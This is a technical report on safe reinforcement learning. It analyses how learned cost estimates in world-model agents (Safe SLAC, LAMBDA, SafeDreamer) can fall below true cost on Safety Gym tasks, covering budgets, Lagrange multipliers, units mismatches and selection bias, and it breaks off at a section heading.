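# Learned cost underestimation in latent world-model agents on Safety Gym benchmarks

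## Safety Gym, cost budgets and the meaning of cost underestimation

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning also assigns a numerical cost to steps where the agent does something harmful, and limits the total cost it may accumulate. In one family of safe agents, neural networks learn a compressed simulator of the agent's surroundings and learn to predict cost inside it. The agent then chooses behaviour that scores well on those predictions. Cost underestimation occurs when the predicted cost is lower than the cost the same behaviour incurs in the real environment.

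A prediction that an agent's behaviour will stay within the limit calls for caution, because the agent chooses behaviour whose predictions look good. An error that makes a dangerous route look safe therefore also makes the agent more likely to take it. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the agent LAMBDA, warns that policy optimisation can exploit inaccuracies in a learned model, and that this can lead to unsafe actions in safety-critical tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) introduced Safe SLAC, and *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) introduced the agent of the same name. All three agents can learn from camera images and were tested on the same family of simulated robot tasks.

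### The constrained problem

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward. The constrained version, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, adds one or more cost functions and a threshold for each. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it as the standard framework for the field and evaluate agents on this problem:

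$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions), $\tau$ is an episode, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $d$ is the cost budget, which a human sets.

A cost budget lets the designer specify the safety requirement directly. The designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, but Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can check before training which size of penalty corresponds to which level of safety. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may keep the agent from learning anything.

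The policy described so far can depend on the full state $s_t$ of the environment. Under partial observability, as with a camera, the agent receives an observation $x_t$ that contains only some of the information in $s_t$. The best policy must then take into account everything the agent has seen and done in the episode. That history is unwieldy, so agents use a compact summary of it. Predicting cost well also depends partly on memory, because a robot that reverses into a danger zone incurs the cost whether or not the zone is in view.

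### Safety Gym and its successor

OpenAI released the Safety Gym benchmark in November 2019. The announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. The benchmark uses a simpler setting, in which simulated robots move around a cluttered floor. It has 18 environments with constraints. Because training on all of them takes a lot of computation, Ray and colleagues recommend a subset of six, SG6, that includes every robot, every task type and both constrained difficulty levels.

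| SG6 task | Robot's job | What incurs cost | Present but free of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Reach a series of goals | Hazards | One vase |
| PointGoal2 | Reach a series of goals | More hazards, vases | – |
| CarGoal1 | Reach a series of goals | Hazards | One vase |
| DoggoGoal1 | Reach a series of goals | Hazards | One vase |
| PointPush1 | Push a box to a series of goals | Hazards | One pillar |
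| PointButton1 | Press the highlighted button | Hazards, gremlins, wrong buttons | – |

Point is a simple robot that turns and moves in a plane, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs and twelve joint controls. Hazards are circles on the ground with no physical presence, so a robot can move through them but incurs a cost. Vases are fragile blocks that the robot can knock about, pillars are rigid, and gremlins move. The environment shuffles the layout at the start of every episode, which stops an agent from memorising one safe route.

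The cost signal is binary by design, equal to 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. According to the documentation of ALF, a code library that includes Safety Gym, any positive cost becomes 1, so two simultaneous violations count the same as one. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the standard budget is 25, which allows a violation on 2.5% of steps on average. Because cost is counted per step, a total cost of 25 could come from one slow crossing of a hazard or 25 brief touches.

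Ray and colleagues gave their own agents sensor readings, including a simplified lidar that detects nearby objects. LAMBDA and Safe SLAC instead receive a 64 by 64 pixel colour image from the robot's viewpoint, which is harder to work from. As and colleagues note that goals and obstacles are not always visible in this image. In DoggoGoal1 the image also leaves out the robot's joint angles. In PointPush1, as Hogewind and colleagues point out, the robot cannot see its surroundings while it pushes the box.

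Safety Gym depended on the software package mujoco-py, which its maintainers stopped supporting after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the benchmark on current software, added robots and tasks, and improved its support for vision. On the *Safe Navigation* page, Safety-Gymnasium's maintainers describe the original as widely used but unmaintained. The new version keeps the familiar tasks. Its *Goal* page lists 8 hazards and one vase at level 1, where the vase adds no cost, and 10 hazards and 10 vases at level 2, where the vases do.

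Huang and colleagues test SafeDreamer on the Safety-Gymnasium successors of every SG6 task except DoggoGoal1. Their agents get both a forward and a rear camera view. Ji and colleagues had also adjusted Safety-Gymnasium's Point and Car robots to reduce excessive oscillation. Scores from Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium are therefore only roughly comparable, even where the task names match.

### The learned parts

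Each of the three agents contains a latent world model, a network that compresses the stream of observations into a latent state and predicts how that state changes when the agent acts. The latent state is a vector that keeps a running summary of the agent's situation. One part of the network, the cost model, predicts the cost of a single step from the latent state. In Safe SLAC and LAMBDA, the cost model outputs the probability that the step is a violation.

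The cost critic (some papers call it a safety critic) is a separate network that estimates the discounted cost from the current state onward, assuming the agent keeps following its current policy. Discounting multiplies a cost $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

An imagined rollout is a stretch of simulated behaviour that starts from a latent state the world model has inferred from real observations. At each step, the policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next latent state, and the cost model predicts the cost. LAMBDA and SafeDreamer learn from such rollouts, while Safe SLAC generates none and trains its critic on recorded experience. SafeDreamer's rollouts run for only 15 steps, so the critic has to estimate any costs later in the episode.

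The last component is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which turns the budget into a price. With $J_r$ for expected return and $J_c$ for expected cost, the agent solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when cost exceeds the budget, making violations weigh more heavily against reward, and shrinks towards zero when cost falls below the budget. Some agents adjust $\lambda$ using measured cost. Others use their own cost estimate, so a bad estimate can distort $\lambda$ too.

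### What counts as underestimation

Write $p^*$ for the real environment, $p_\phi$ for the learned world model and $\hat c_t$ for the cost it predicts. For a policy $\pi$, a distribution of starting states $\rho$, a horizon of $H$ steps and a discount $\gamma$, there are two quantities to compare:

$$J_c = \mathbb{E}_{\rho,\,\pi,\,p^*}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t c_t\Big], \qquad \hat J_c = \mathbb{E}_{\rho,\,\pi,\,p_\phi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t \hat c_t\Big]$$

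Cost underestimation means that the estimated cost is lower than the true cost, $\hat J_c < J_c$. For a critic, the critic's output replaces $\hat J_c$. Huang and colleagues similarly define cost under the world model separately from cost under the true dynamics. Their optimisation problem constrains the cost under the world model.

The two expressions share $\pi$, $\rho$, $H$ and $\gamma$, so a fair comparison must use the same ones for both quantities. They are easy to mismatch because the policy changes during training, and a critic may still reflect an earlier version of it. Starting states also differ, since robots in Safety-Gymnasium begin each episode in a safe region, while imagined rollouts start from states throughout the agent's recorded experience. Even a perfect critic's average over those recorded states would therefore differ from the cost of a fresh episode.

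Short rollouts make it hard to predict the cost of a full episode. SafeDreamer's planner divides a rollout's predicted cost by the rollout's length and multiplies by the episode's length. For a 1,000-step episode, one predicted violation in a 15-step rollout becomes a projected episode cost of about 67. That projection may be a sound basis for rejecting a plan, but it is a poor forecast if the robot touches one hazard and then continues without further violations.

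Of the four, units are the most likely to mislead. Safe SLAC uses a cost discount of 0.995 and applies each chosen action for two simulator steps, summing the costs. If a policy sits exactly on the budget, with its 25 violations spread evenly over the episode, it incurs a cost of 0.05 per decision, and the discounted sum is about $0.05/(1-0.995)=10$. A perfect critic would therefore output about 10 for a policy whose measured cost is 25. Comparing the two numbers directly would make the critic appear to underestimate cost by 60%, even though its estimate is correct.

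The definition also concerns averages. A single episode that has a higher cost than predicted is just noise, and some noise remains even over the ten evaluation episodes that these papers typically use. The learned estimate can also be too high. Huang and colleagues set SafeDreamer's budget at 2 rather than zero for vision tasks because the estimate might be slightly positive even in a completely safe state, and the planner could then reject every available plan.

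### Look-alikes on a cost curve

Cost underestimation is one of several possible explanations when a published curve shows cost above the budget or a video shows a supposedly safe robot hitting things.

A multiplier that adjusts too slowly will leave cost above the budget even when every cost estimate is right, because the penalty on cost is still too low. Safe SLAC's cost on DoggoGoal1 ended slightly above the limit until Hogewind and colleagues tripled the multiplier's learning rate, which made the agent markedly safer but somewhat reduced its reward. They conclude that their procedure is sensitive to that setting. This is decent evidence that the multiplier was too slow, but the critic may still have underestimated cost, since a higher penalty can also compensate for low estimates.

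Agents with no world model also overshoot the cost limit. Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier, finished PointGoal1 with a cost 1.5 times the limit. They also found that the cost of multiplier-based methods tends to swing around the limit during training, and that a PID controller reduces these swings by reacting to the trend in cost as well as its current level.

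A cost function that omits a hazard produces a different mismatch, in which behaviour looks dangerous but measured and predicted cost are both low. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that hand-written safety specifications can fail this way, and the vase in Goal1 and the pillar in Push1 are harmless examples from their benchmark. These exemptions are easy to overlook. For example, As and colleagues describe hitting any object other than the goals and the pushable box as unsafe, but under the benchmark's standard settings, hitting the Goal1 vase incurs no cost. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page, the newer benchmark has the same exemption. Footage of a robot hitting that vase is therefore no evidence about its cost model.

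The constraint applies to the mean cost across episodes. Nine episodes with no violations and one with 250 have a mean of exactly 25, so an agent that predicts 25 has estimated its expected cost correctly. As and colleagues suggest reading the constraint as a bound on the probability of visiting harmful states. With a budget of 25, this holds only for the average step, where the bound is 2.5%, and every episode could still contain a violation. Ray and colleagues mention stricter formulations, including chance constraints, which cap the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some level, and constraints on conditional value at risk, which is the expected cost over the worst chosen fraction of episodes. An agent could break either of these even if its estimate of the mean was perfect.

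### Measured cost without predicted cost

One could tell most of these cases apart by plotting predicted and measured cost together, but the standard protocol doesn't require this. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the average return per episode, the average cost per episode and the cost rate over the whole of training, all of which come from the environment. The learning curves for LAMBDA, Safe SLAC and SafeDreamer follow this practice and show measured cost without predicted cost.

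A cost curve above the budget is therefore equally consistent with an estimate that is too low and a multiplier that responds too slowly. Staying below the budget does not show that the estimate is accurate either, because a multiplier that responds to measured cost can keep rising until the agent behaves safely, even when the critic's estimates are far too low. An agent that deliberately uses a high estimate to allow for model uncertainty, as LAMBDA does, may also stay under budget while its typical prediction is too low.

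Hogewind and colleagues considered setting Safe SLAC's multiplier from the critic's average prediction, as earlier work had done, but report that bias in the critic was enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies. They don't give the size or direction of the bias. Underestimation is the natural interpretation, because a critic that underestimates cost would keep the multiplier too small. But comparing a discounted prediction with an undiscounted budget could have the same effect, and their description does not make clear which was responsible.

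## How Safe SLAC, LAMBDA and SafeDreamer learn and use cost estimates

Hogewind and colleagues set Safe SLAC's multiplier from measured cost to avoid the critic's bias, but the policy still learns from the critic's estimates. LAMBDA uses imagined cost both to train the policy and to set the multiplier. SafeDreamer has three variants that differ in how they use cost estimates, and one has no multiplier. These choices determine how far a low estimate can skew the policy before real violations correct it.

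### Safe SLAC's critic and multiplier

Safe SLAC adds safety to an earlier agent called the stochastic latent actor-critic (SLAC). After each action, one network predicts the next latent state from the current one, and a second network infers that state again using the new camera image. With $x$ for the image, $z$ for the latent state, $p$ for the predictions and $q$ for the inference, the world model minimises

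$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\sum_{t}\Big[-\log p(x_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1})-\log p(r_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1})-\log p(c_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\Big]$$

The first three terms train the latent state to contain enough information to reconstruct the image, the reward and the cost. The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the inferred state is from the predicted one. The cost model outputs a single probability, which defines a Bernoulli distribution.

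The cost model's Bernoulli variable can only be 0 or 1, but each decision covers two simulator steps, so a decision that leaves the robot inside a hazard throughout costs 2. This mismatch probably does little harm, because the critic learns from recorded costs and the cost model only helps to make the latent state informative about safety.

The cost critic $Q^c(z,a)$ scores an action $a$ in a latent state $z$. It learns by temporal differences, which means that its training target includes its own estimate for the next step:

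$$Q^c(z_t,a_t)\;\leftarrow\; c_t+\gamma_c\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\bar Q^c(z_{t+1},a')\big]$$

Here $c_t$ is a recorded cost, $\gamma_c$ is the cost discount of 0.995, and $\bar Q^c$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic that keeps training stable. A policy whose cost exactly equals the budget incurs 0.05 per decision, so the correct estimate is about 10. Recorded costs then make up only 0.5% of an average target, and the critic's earlier output makes up the rest. A low estimate therefore lowers its own target, and real costs correct it only gradually.

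Safe SLAC's critic may also misjudge costs because it trains on less information than the agent has when it acts. When the agent acts, its latent state summarises the whole episode so far. During training, Safe SLAC infers latent states from stored sequences of only ten decisions, so those states contain no information about a hazard that left the camera's view before the sequence began.

The policy minimises

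$$\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\log\pi(a\mid z)-Q^r(z,a)+\lambda\,Q^c(z,a)\big]$$

where the first term favours randomness (entropy), which keeps the agent exploring, $Q^r$ is the reward critic and $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Only differences between actions matter in this loss. If the critic is too low by the same amount for every action available in a state, the policy doesn't change. If its output is half the true cost everywhere, doubling $\lambda$ restores the right penalty. But suppose that one route really costs 4 and another costs 1, and the critic outputs 1 for both. No value of $\lambda$ will then steer the robot towards the safer route. So a critic can underestimate cost badly and do no harm, while a critic that is right on average can do plenty.

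After training episodes, Safe SLAC compares the undiscounted measured cost with the budget and adjusts the multiplier, with a learning rate $\eta$:

$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\Big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\Big(\sum_{t}c_t-d\Big)\Big)$$

Hogewind and colleagues describe this rule in words, but the loss they print for $\lambda$ has the budget outside the product and the wrong sign, so taken literally it could never raise the multiplier. They also give two values for the learning rate $\eta$, $2\times10^{-6}$ in their discussion of results and $2\times10^{-4}$ in their list of settings. This hundredfold difference matters because $\eta$ controls how quickly real violations make up for a weak critic.

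### LAMBDA's imagined costs

LAMBDA uses a recurrent state-space model whose latent state combines a deterministic memory with a random part. It trains its critics and policy on imagined rollouts, so errors in the cost model affect them directly.

The cost model is a binary classifier. Violations become rare in the data as the agent gets safer, so As and colleagues give unsafe steps more weight in the classifier's loss. This tends to raise the predicted probability of a violation. If violations counted ten times as much as safe steps, a well-trained classifier would output about 17% when the true probability is 2%. They don't state the weight they used, so readers can't work out the size of this effect from the paper.

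The opposite error is also possible in LAMBDA, which likewise repeats each action for two simulator steps. If it sums the two costs as Safe SLAC does, an action that keeps the agent inside a hazard for both steps has a cost of 2. A classifier whose output cannot exceed 1 would underestimate that cost by at least half. In LAMBDA, this error would affect the policy.

LAMBDA represents its uncertainty about the world model with Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian (SWAG), which tracks how the weights of one network move during training and fits a normal distribution to them. The agent draws five sets of weights from this distribution, which gives it five slightly different world models. LAMBDA uses SWAG rather than a set of separately trained networks because SWAG needs less memory and computation.

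Each LAMBDA update begins with 32 recorded sequences of 50 steps. From each of these 1,600 states, all five models simulate the current policy for 15 steps, for a total of 120,000 imagined steps. LAMBDA performs 100 updates per real episode, so it learns from 12 million imagined steps for every 1,000 real ones.

LAMBDA then combines the cost model and the cost critic $v^c$ into one estimate. Write $\kappa$ for a mixing weight of 0.95 (the papers call it $\lambda$ as well, which is confusing). For every step except the last,

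$$V^c(s_t)=\hat c_t+\gamma_c\big[(1-\kappa)\,v^c(s_{t+1})+\kappa\,V^c(s_{t+1})\big]$$

and at the last step $V^c$ is the critic's output. Imagined costs count in full at first and fade with distance, and the critic fills in the rest. With LAMBDA's discount of 0.995 and a steady rate of violations, the cost model contributes only about 5% of the estimate at the start of a rollout. The cost model's share is much larger when the danger is close and the path afterwards is clear.

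LAMBDA makes this calculation in each of the five models and keeps the highest cost estimate. It separately keeps the highest reward estimate, which may come from a different model. The high reward estimate encourages exploration, and the high cost estimate is meant to keep that exploration safe. Both critics train on these highest values, so pessimism about cost also builds up in the cost critic.

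Yarden As and colleagues justify taking the maximum by assuming that the true dynamics belong to a set of plausible world models. The highest cost over the whole set then can't be below the true cost. Taking the maximum over only five samples doesn't guarantee this. If the five estimates are normally distributed, their maximum is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above their mean. This margin is useful where the models disagree, but it shrinks to zero where they agree. All five models come from a single training run, so they may well make the same errors.

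The multiplier follows the same imagined cost:

$$\hat J_c=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1H\sum_{t}V^c(s_t)\Big],\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\mu_k(\hat J_c-d)\big)$$

LAMBDA uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty to the usual product of multiplier and overshoot. The policy's loss contains

$$\Psi=\lambda_k(\hat J_c-d)+\frac{\mu_k}{2}(\hat J_c-d)^2$$

as long as $\lambda_k+\mu_k(\hat J_c-d)$ is at least zero, and a constant otherwise. The coefficient $\mu_k$ never decreases during training. Differentiating $\Psi$ with respect to $\hat J_c$ gives $\lambda_k+\mu_k(\hat J_c-d)$, which is exactly the updated multiplier. If imagined cost stays below the budget for long enough, the multiplier reaches zero and the policy's loss no longer discourages violations, whatever the measured cost is.

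The level of the estimate therefore matters in LAMBDA, although it largely doesn't in Safe SLAC, and its units become a problem. For a policy whose measured cost equals the budget of 25, the correct discounted estimate is again about 10. If LAMBDA compared that estimate with the budget, the multiplier would fall, and the estimate would reach 25 only when measured cost was about 62. The scale is even less certain because the pseudocode sums $V^c$ over the rollout, while the formula averages it. The sum would be about 150 for the same policy.

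The paper doesn't describe a conversion between the two scales, but As and colleagues refer readers to their code for important details, and the code may contain one. They also recommend tuning the cost discount to improve constraint satisfaction, which would make sense if the discount changes the size of imagined cost relative to the budget. LAMBDA finished all six SG6 tasks with a measured cost below 25, so a conversion, the pessimism or something else must have compensated for any mismatch.

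### SafeDreamer's three variants

Huang and colleagues built SafeDreamer on DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent that learns from imagined rollouts. The world model is again a recurrent state-space model, trained with a loss that adds the errors in reconstructed images, rewards and costs to a divergence between predicted and inferred states. SafeDreamer uses a single world model and does not sample models from a posterior or take a maximum over them.

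The variant called OSRP, for online safety-reward planning, searches for a plan before every decision. Its planner is a constrained version of the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly draws random plans and moves the distribution towards the best of them:

1. Draw 500 action sequences, each 15 decisions long, from a normal distribution.
2. Simulate each sequence in the world model, starting from the current latent state, and estimate its reward and cost.
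3. Count a sequence as safe if its predicted cost, scaled up to a whole episode, is below the budget.
4. If enough sequences are safe, drop the others and rank the safe ones by reward. If too few are safe, rank all of them by predicted cost, lowest first, and ignore reward.
5. Fit a new normal distribution to the top of the ranking and start again.

After six rounds, the planner draws an action sequence from the final distribution. The robot carries out only the first action, and then the planner starts again. One decision therefore takes 3,000 candidate plans and 45,000 imagined steps. The planner can also include sequences from a policy that SafeDreamer trains only for reward, but the published settings for camera tasks use none.

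The planner never checks the predicted cost of the action sequence it finally draws. If half of the best plans go around a hazard on the left and half on the right, their average goes through it. Further rounds will usually settle on one side, but measured cost could still exceed the predicted cost of the plans that passed the check, even with a perfect world model.

OSRP's safety test adds up the cost model's predictions over the plan's 15 decisions and extrapolates. It leaves out the cost critic because Huang and colleagues wanted to avoid the critic's errors. SafeDreamer repeats each action for four simulator steps, so a plan covers only 60 steps of a 1,000-step episode, and the test does not account for hazards the robot would reach later.

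OSRP-Lag adds the cost critic and a multiplier to deal with this. The safety test stays the same, but the planner ranks safe sequences by $\hat J_r-\lambda\hat J_c$, where $\hat J_c$ combines the cost model and critic as LAMBDA's $V^c$ does. A PID controller sets $\lambda$ from the measured cost of real episodes, so this variant, like Safe SLAC, has a direct check on its estimates.

Measured cost is only a limited check on the cost model. SafeDreamer caps the multiplier at 0.1, and the controller's proportional term is 0.1 times the overshoot, so with a budget of 2, a measured cost of 3 is enough to reach the cap. An episode with 50 violations raises the penalty no further. The multiplier also affects only the ranking of plans that have passed the safety test. If the cost model is so wrong that dangerous plans pass, measured cost can give the critic's estimate more weight in that ranking,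 but it can't make the test stricter.

In the pseudocode, the controller's integral term adds up increases in cost from one episode to the next and never shrinks, whereas a standard controller would add up the gap between cost and budget. If the code follows the pseudocode, ordinary noise in episode cost would eventually push the multiplier to its cap and keep it there. The evaluation command for OSRP-Lag in Huang and colleagues' README sets the initial penalty to 0.1, the same value as the cap. This is weak evidence that the multiplier spends much of its time at the cap.

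Searching before every action can be too slow for real-time use, so BSRP-Lag uses background planning instead. It trains a policy on 15-step imagined rollouts, and the agent then acts directly from that policy. As in LAMBDA, an augmented Lagrangian uses imagined cost to set both the policy's penalty and the multiplier.

Huang and colleagues add up the 15 cost estimates in a SafeDreamer rollout instead of averaging them, because they found that this brought the policy closer to zero cost. Each estimate already covers the discounted future, so the sum counts most future costs many times over. With SafeDreamer's discount of 0.997, a policy with two violations per episode, spread evenly over 250 decisions, has a cost of 0.008 per decision and a discounted future cost of about $0.008/0.003\approx2.7$. Fifteen such estimates add up to about 40, while the budget is 2. On these assumptions, the estimates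 would have to be about 20 times too low before the multiplier stopped rising for a policy that actually costs 2 per episode.

### Why the budget is 2 and not 0

OSRP is supposed to reach almost zero cost, so a budget of zero looks like the obvious choice. The arithmetic of the safety test shows why it fails. A plan passes if

$$\frac{L}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\hat c_t<b$$

where $H=15$ is the planning horizon, $L$ is the episode length and $b$ is the budget. With $L=1000$ and $b=2$, the predicted cost of the whole plan must stay below $2\times15/1000=0.03$. Discounting hardly changes anything over 15 decisions, so a predicted cost of 0.002 per decision uses up the entire allowance.

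A cost model can easily be wrong by that much, and with a budget of zero, the small costs that Huang and colleagues expect it to predict even in safe states put every plan over budget. The planner then ranks plans by predicted cost alone, and standing still scores very well at the start of an episode. Huang and colleagues report that planning under these conditions is too conservative to converge. A budget of 2 tolerates a background error of just under 0.002 per decision, although an error of 0.0015 already uses three quarters of the budget.

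SafeDreamer's version for low-dimensional sensor readings supports this explanation. It calculates cost from the reconstructed observations rather than using the cost model's output directly. Huang and colleagues could set the budget to zero there, although the test would have to accept a cost equal to the budget, since no plan can have a negative cost. BSRP-Lag also worked with a budget of zero on some camera tasks, but needed more data. It has no pass-or-fail test, so a small positive error adds to the penalty without ruling out every plan.

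It is unclear whether $L$ counts simulator steps or decisions. The paper defines it only as the episode length, and the README doesn't clarify this. An episode lasts 1,000 simulator steps, but only 250 decisions when each action lasts four steps. The training pseudocode loops from 1 to $L$, executing one action each time, which would suggest 250 if the repetition happens inside the environment. However, the evaluation section gives the episode length as 1,000. OmniSafe, a code library from which Huang and colleagues took several of their comparison algorithms, contains a related planner that multiplies predicted cost by a fixed 1,000 divided by the horizon, but that planner isn't part of SafeDreamer's own code.

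The two readings give quite different tests:

| Budget | Highest total cost for a plan, $L=1000$ | Per decision | Highest total cost for a plan, $L=250$ | Per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.008 |
| 25 | 0.375 | 0.025 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Since $H$ counts decisions, it should be 250 if the cost model predicts the total cost over all four repeated steps. Using 1,000 would then overstate the projected episode cost by a factor of four, so a budget of 2 would act like a budget of 0.5. The explanation for avoiding zero applies with either value of $H$.

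The budget determines how low a plan's predicted risk must be. Suppose a plan's only predicted cost is a single possible violation. With $L=1000$, a budget of 2 admits the plan only if the predicted probability of that violation is below 3%, while a budget of 25 admits it below 37.5%. The stricter budget gives some protection against moderate underestimation, since it rejects a plan with a true risk of 20% even if the cost model predicts only 4%. If the model predicts 2%, the plan passes, and OSRP has no multiplier that could respond to the violations that follow.

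### Measured and imagined cost as signals for the multiplier

Suppose an agent's cost estimate is a fixed fraction $k$ of the true cost, in the same units. A multiplier updated from measured cost keeps rising until the true cost falls to the budget $d$, whatever the value of $k$. A multiplier updated from imagined cost stops rising when the estimate falls to $d$, which leaves the true cost at $d/k$. With a budget of 25, this gives a true cost of 50 if the estimate is half the true cost, and 12.5 if the estimate is twice the true cost, which is safe but may reduce reward.

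On this argument, measured cost looks like the better signal, but it has drawbacks. It is available only once per episode, while LAMBDA updates its multiplier 100 times between episodes. The cost of a single episode is also a noisy estimate of the average. The robot has to commit violations before the multiplier can respond to them, whereas imagined cost can raise the penalty on a dangerous behaviour the robot has never tried. Yarden As and colleagues suggest that if designers built in knowledge of which states incur cost, an agent like LAMBDA might learn to satisfy its constraints from imagined experience alone, without violating them in the real world.

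Updating the multiplier from measured cost also corrects only the total cost. If a critic for PointButton1 detects the fixed hazards but misses the moving gremlins, violations raise the multiplier, and the robot stays further from hazards than it needs to but hardly changes its behaviour around gremlins. The total may fall back below the budget of 25, but with less reward. If collisions with gremlins alone exceed the budget, raising the multiplier may not help at all.

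All of these agents also have a slower means of correction, because they store the costs of real episodes and train on them. A violation that the cost model failed to predict becomes a training example, which should improve later predictions. For LAMBDA, OSRP and BSRP-Lag, this is the only way that measured cost influences behaviour. Retraining works as long as the latent state contains enough information to tell the dangerous situation from a safe one. The last column of the table lists the errors that could persist when retraining falls short.

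| Agent | Cost estimate that steers behaviour | Signal for the multiplier | Where a low estimate could go uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe SLAC | Cost critic, which learns from recorded costs | Measured episode cost | Errors confined to certain actions or hazards, which a single multiplier cannot fix |
| LAMBDA | Highest of five imagined estimates from cost model and critic | Imagined cost | Errors common to all five models, which lower the policy's penalty and the multiplier together |
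| SafeDreamer, OSRP | Cost model's 15-decision total, scaled to an episode | No multiplier | Hazards that the cost model misses or that lie beyond the plan |
| SafeDreamer, OSRP-Lag | The same test, then cost model and critic for ranking | Measured episode cost, with a cap of 0.1 on the multiplier | Dangerous plans that pass the test, especially once the multiplier reaches its cap |
| SafeDreamer, BSRP-Lag | Imagined cost from cost model and critic | Imagined cost, summed over 15 steps | Errors large enough to outweigh the summing, or confined to certain actions |

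## Theory of why learned cost can fall below true cost

An agent that uses cost estimates to choose its behaviour tends to favour behaviour whose cost is underestimated, even if the estimates are too high as often as too low. This selection effect requires very few assumptions. Scarce violations, errors in the world model and learning from earlier estimates can add to it. A mismatch of units can also make the learned cost look too low, even when the learning has gone perfectly well.

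### Selection

Let an agent compare several options with true costs $Q_i$, and let its estimates be $Q_i+\varepsilon_i$, where every error $\varepsilon_i$ has a mean of zero. The lowest estimate can't be higher than the estimate for any particular option $j$:

$$\min_i\,(Q_i+\varepsilon_i)\;\le\;Q_j+\varepsilon_j$$

Taking expectations removes $\varepsilon_j$. What remains holds for every $j$, including the option that is really cheapest, so

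$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i\,(Q_i+\varepsilon_i)\big]\;\le\;\min_i Q_i$$

The errors don't have to be independent or normally distributed. The inequality is strict if they sometimes keep the option with the lowest true cost from having the lowest estimate. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) use this result to explain why safe agents without a world model underestimate cost. They credit the result to a 1993 paper by Thrun and Schwartz.

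Real agents weigh cost against reward, but the argument carries over. Suppose the agent picks the option $k$ with the highest $R_i-\lambda(Q_i+\varepsilon_i)$, where the rewards $R_i$ are known, and write $S_i=R_i-\lambda Q_i$ for the true score. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[S_k-\lambda\varepsilon_k]\;\ge\;\max_i S_i\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[S_k]$$

and therefore $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_k]\le 0$. With a positive multiplier, the cost estimate of the chosen option is too low on average whenever the errors influence the choice. With a multiplier of zero, cost errors have no influence and this source of bias disappears.

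SafeDreamer's planner also applies a pass-or-fail test, which is a cruder form of selection. If 500 plans all have a true cost of 3, their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the limit is 2, then a plan passes when its error is below $-1$. The probability of this is 15.9%, so about 79 plans pass, all of them unsafe. Their estimates average about 1.5, half the true cost. Greater accuracy helps a great deal, since only about 11 plans would pass if the standard deviation were 0.5.

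Ranking by reward can then favor unsafe plans even when few of them pass the test. Suppose that only 100 of the 500 plans cut through a hazard at a cost of 3, while the other 400 go around it at a cost of 1. About 336 safe plans and 16 unsafe ones pass. If cutting through is quicker, the 16 unsafe plans have the highest rewards, so the planner ranks them first even though they make up less than 5% of the plans that passed.

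The weak point of this example is its assumption that errors are independent, because one network scores all 500 plans and similar plans will share most of their errors. With correlated errors, an average of 79 unsafe plans still pass, but the number varies more. If all the errors are identical, all 500 plans pass 16% of the time and none pass the other 84%. If 90% of the error variance is common to all plans, the chance that none pass is still roughly 50%.

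An error shared by all plans also can't make one plan look better than another. The lowest of 500 independent estimates is on average about 3.0 standard deviations too low. If the estimates share 90% of their error variance, this falls to about 1.0. Correlated errors therefore reduce the underestimation caused by selection, but they leave the agent exposed to a shared error that comparing more plans won't reveal.

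LAMBDA uses the highest of five cost estimates, which would offset only part of the effect. If each of the 500 plans received the highest of five independent estimates, the lowest result would still be about 0.65 standard deviations below the true cost. LAMBDA trains a policy rather than comparing 500 plans, so this example only illustrates how selection can more than cancel a fixed amount of pessimism.

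Selection also requires errors that persist across rollouts. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) analysed REINFORCE, a basic training method that makes actions more likely when the rollouts containing them score well. They proved that fresh zero-mean noise in each rollout's reward leaves the average policy update unchanged, and that using more rollouts reduces the added variance. Averaging over more rollouts does not remove a systematic error that varies with the policy. The same reasoning applies to cost, which enters the update as negative reward.

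A cost network's errors are mostly systematic, even if they scatter around zero across states. The network is a fixed function between training updates, so simulating the same plan again reproduces the same error. LAMBDA trains its policy on 12 million imagined steps per episode, which gives the policy many opportunities to drift towards actions whose cost the network underestimates.

### Bootstrapping

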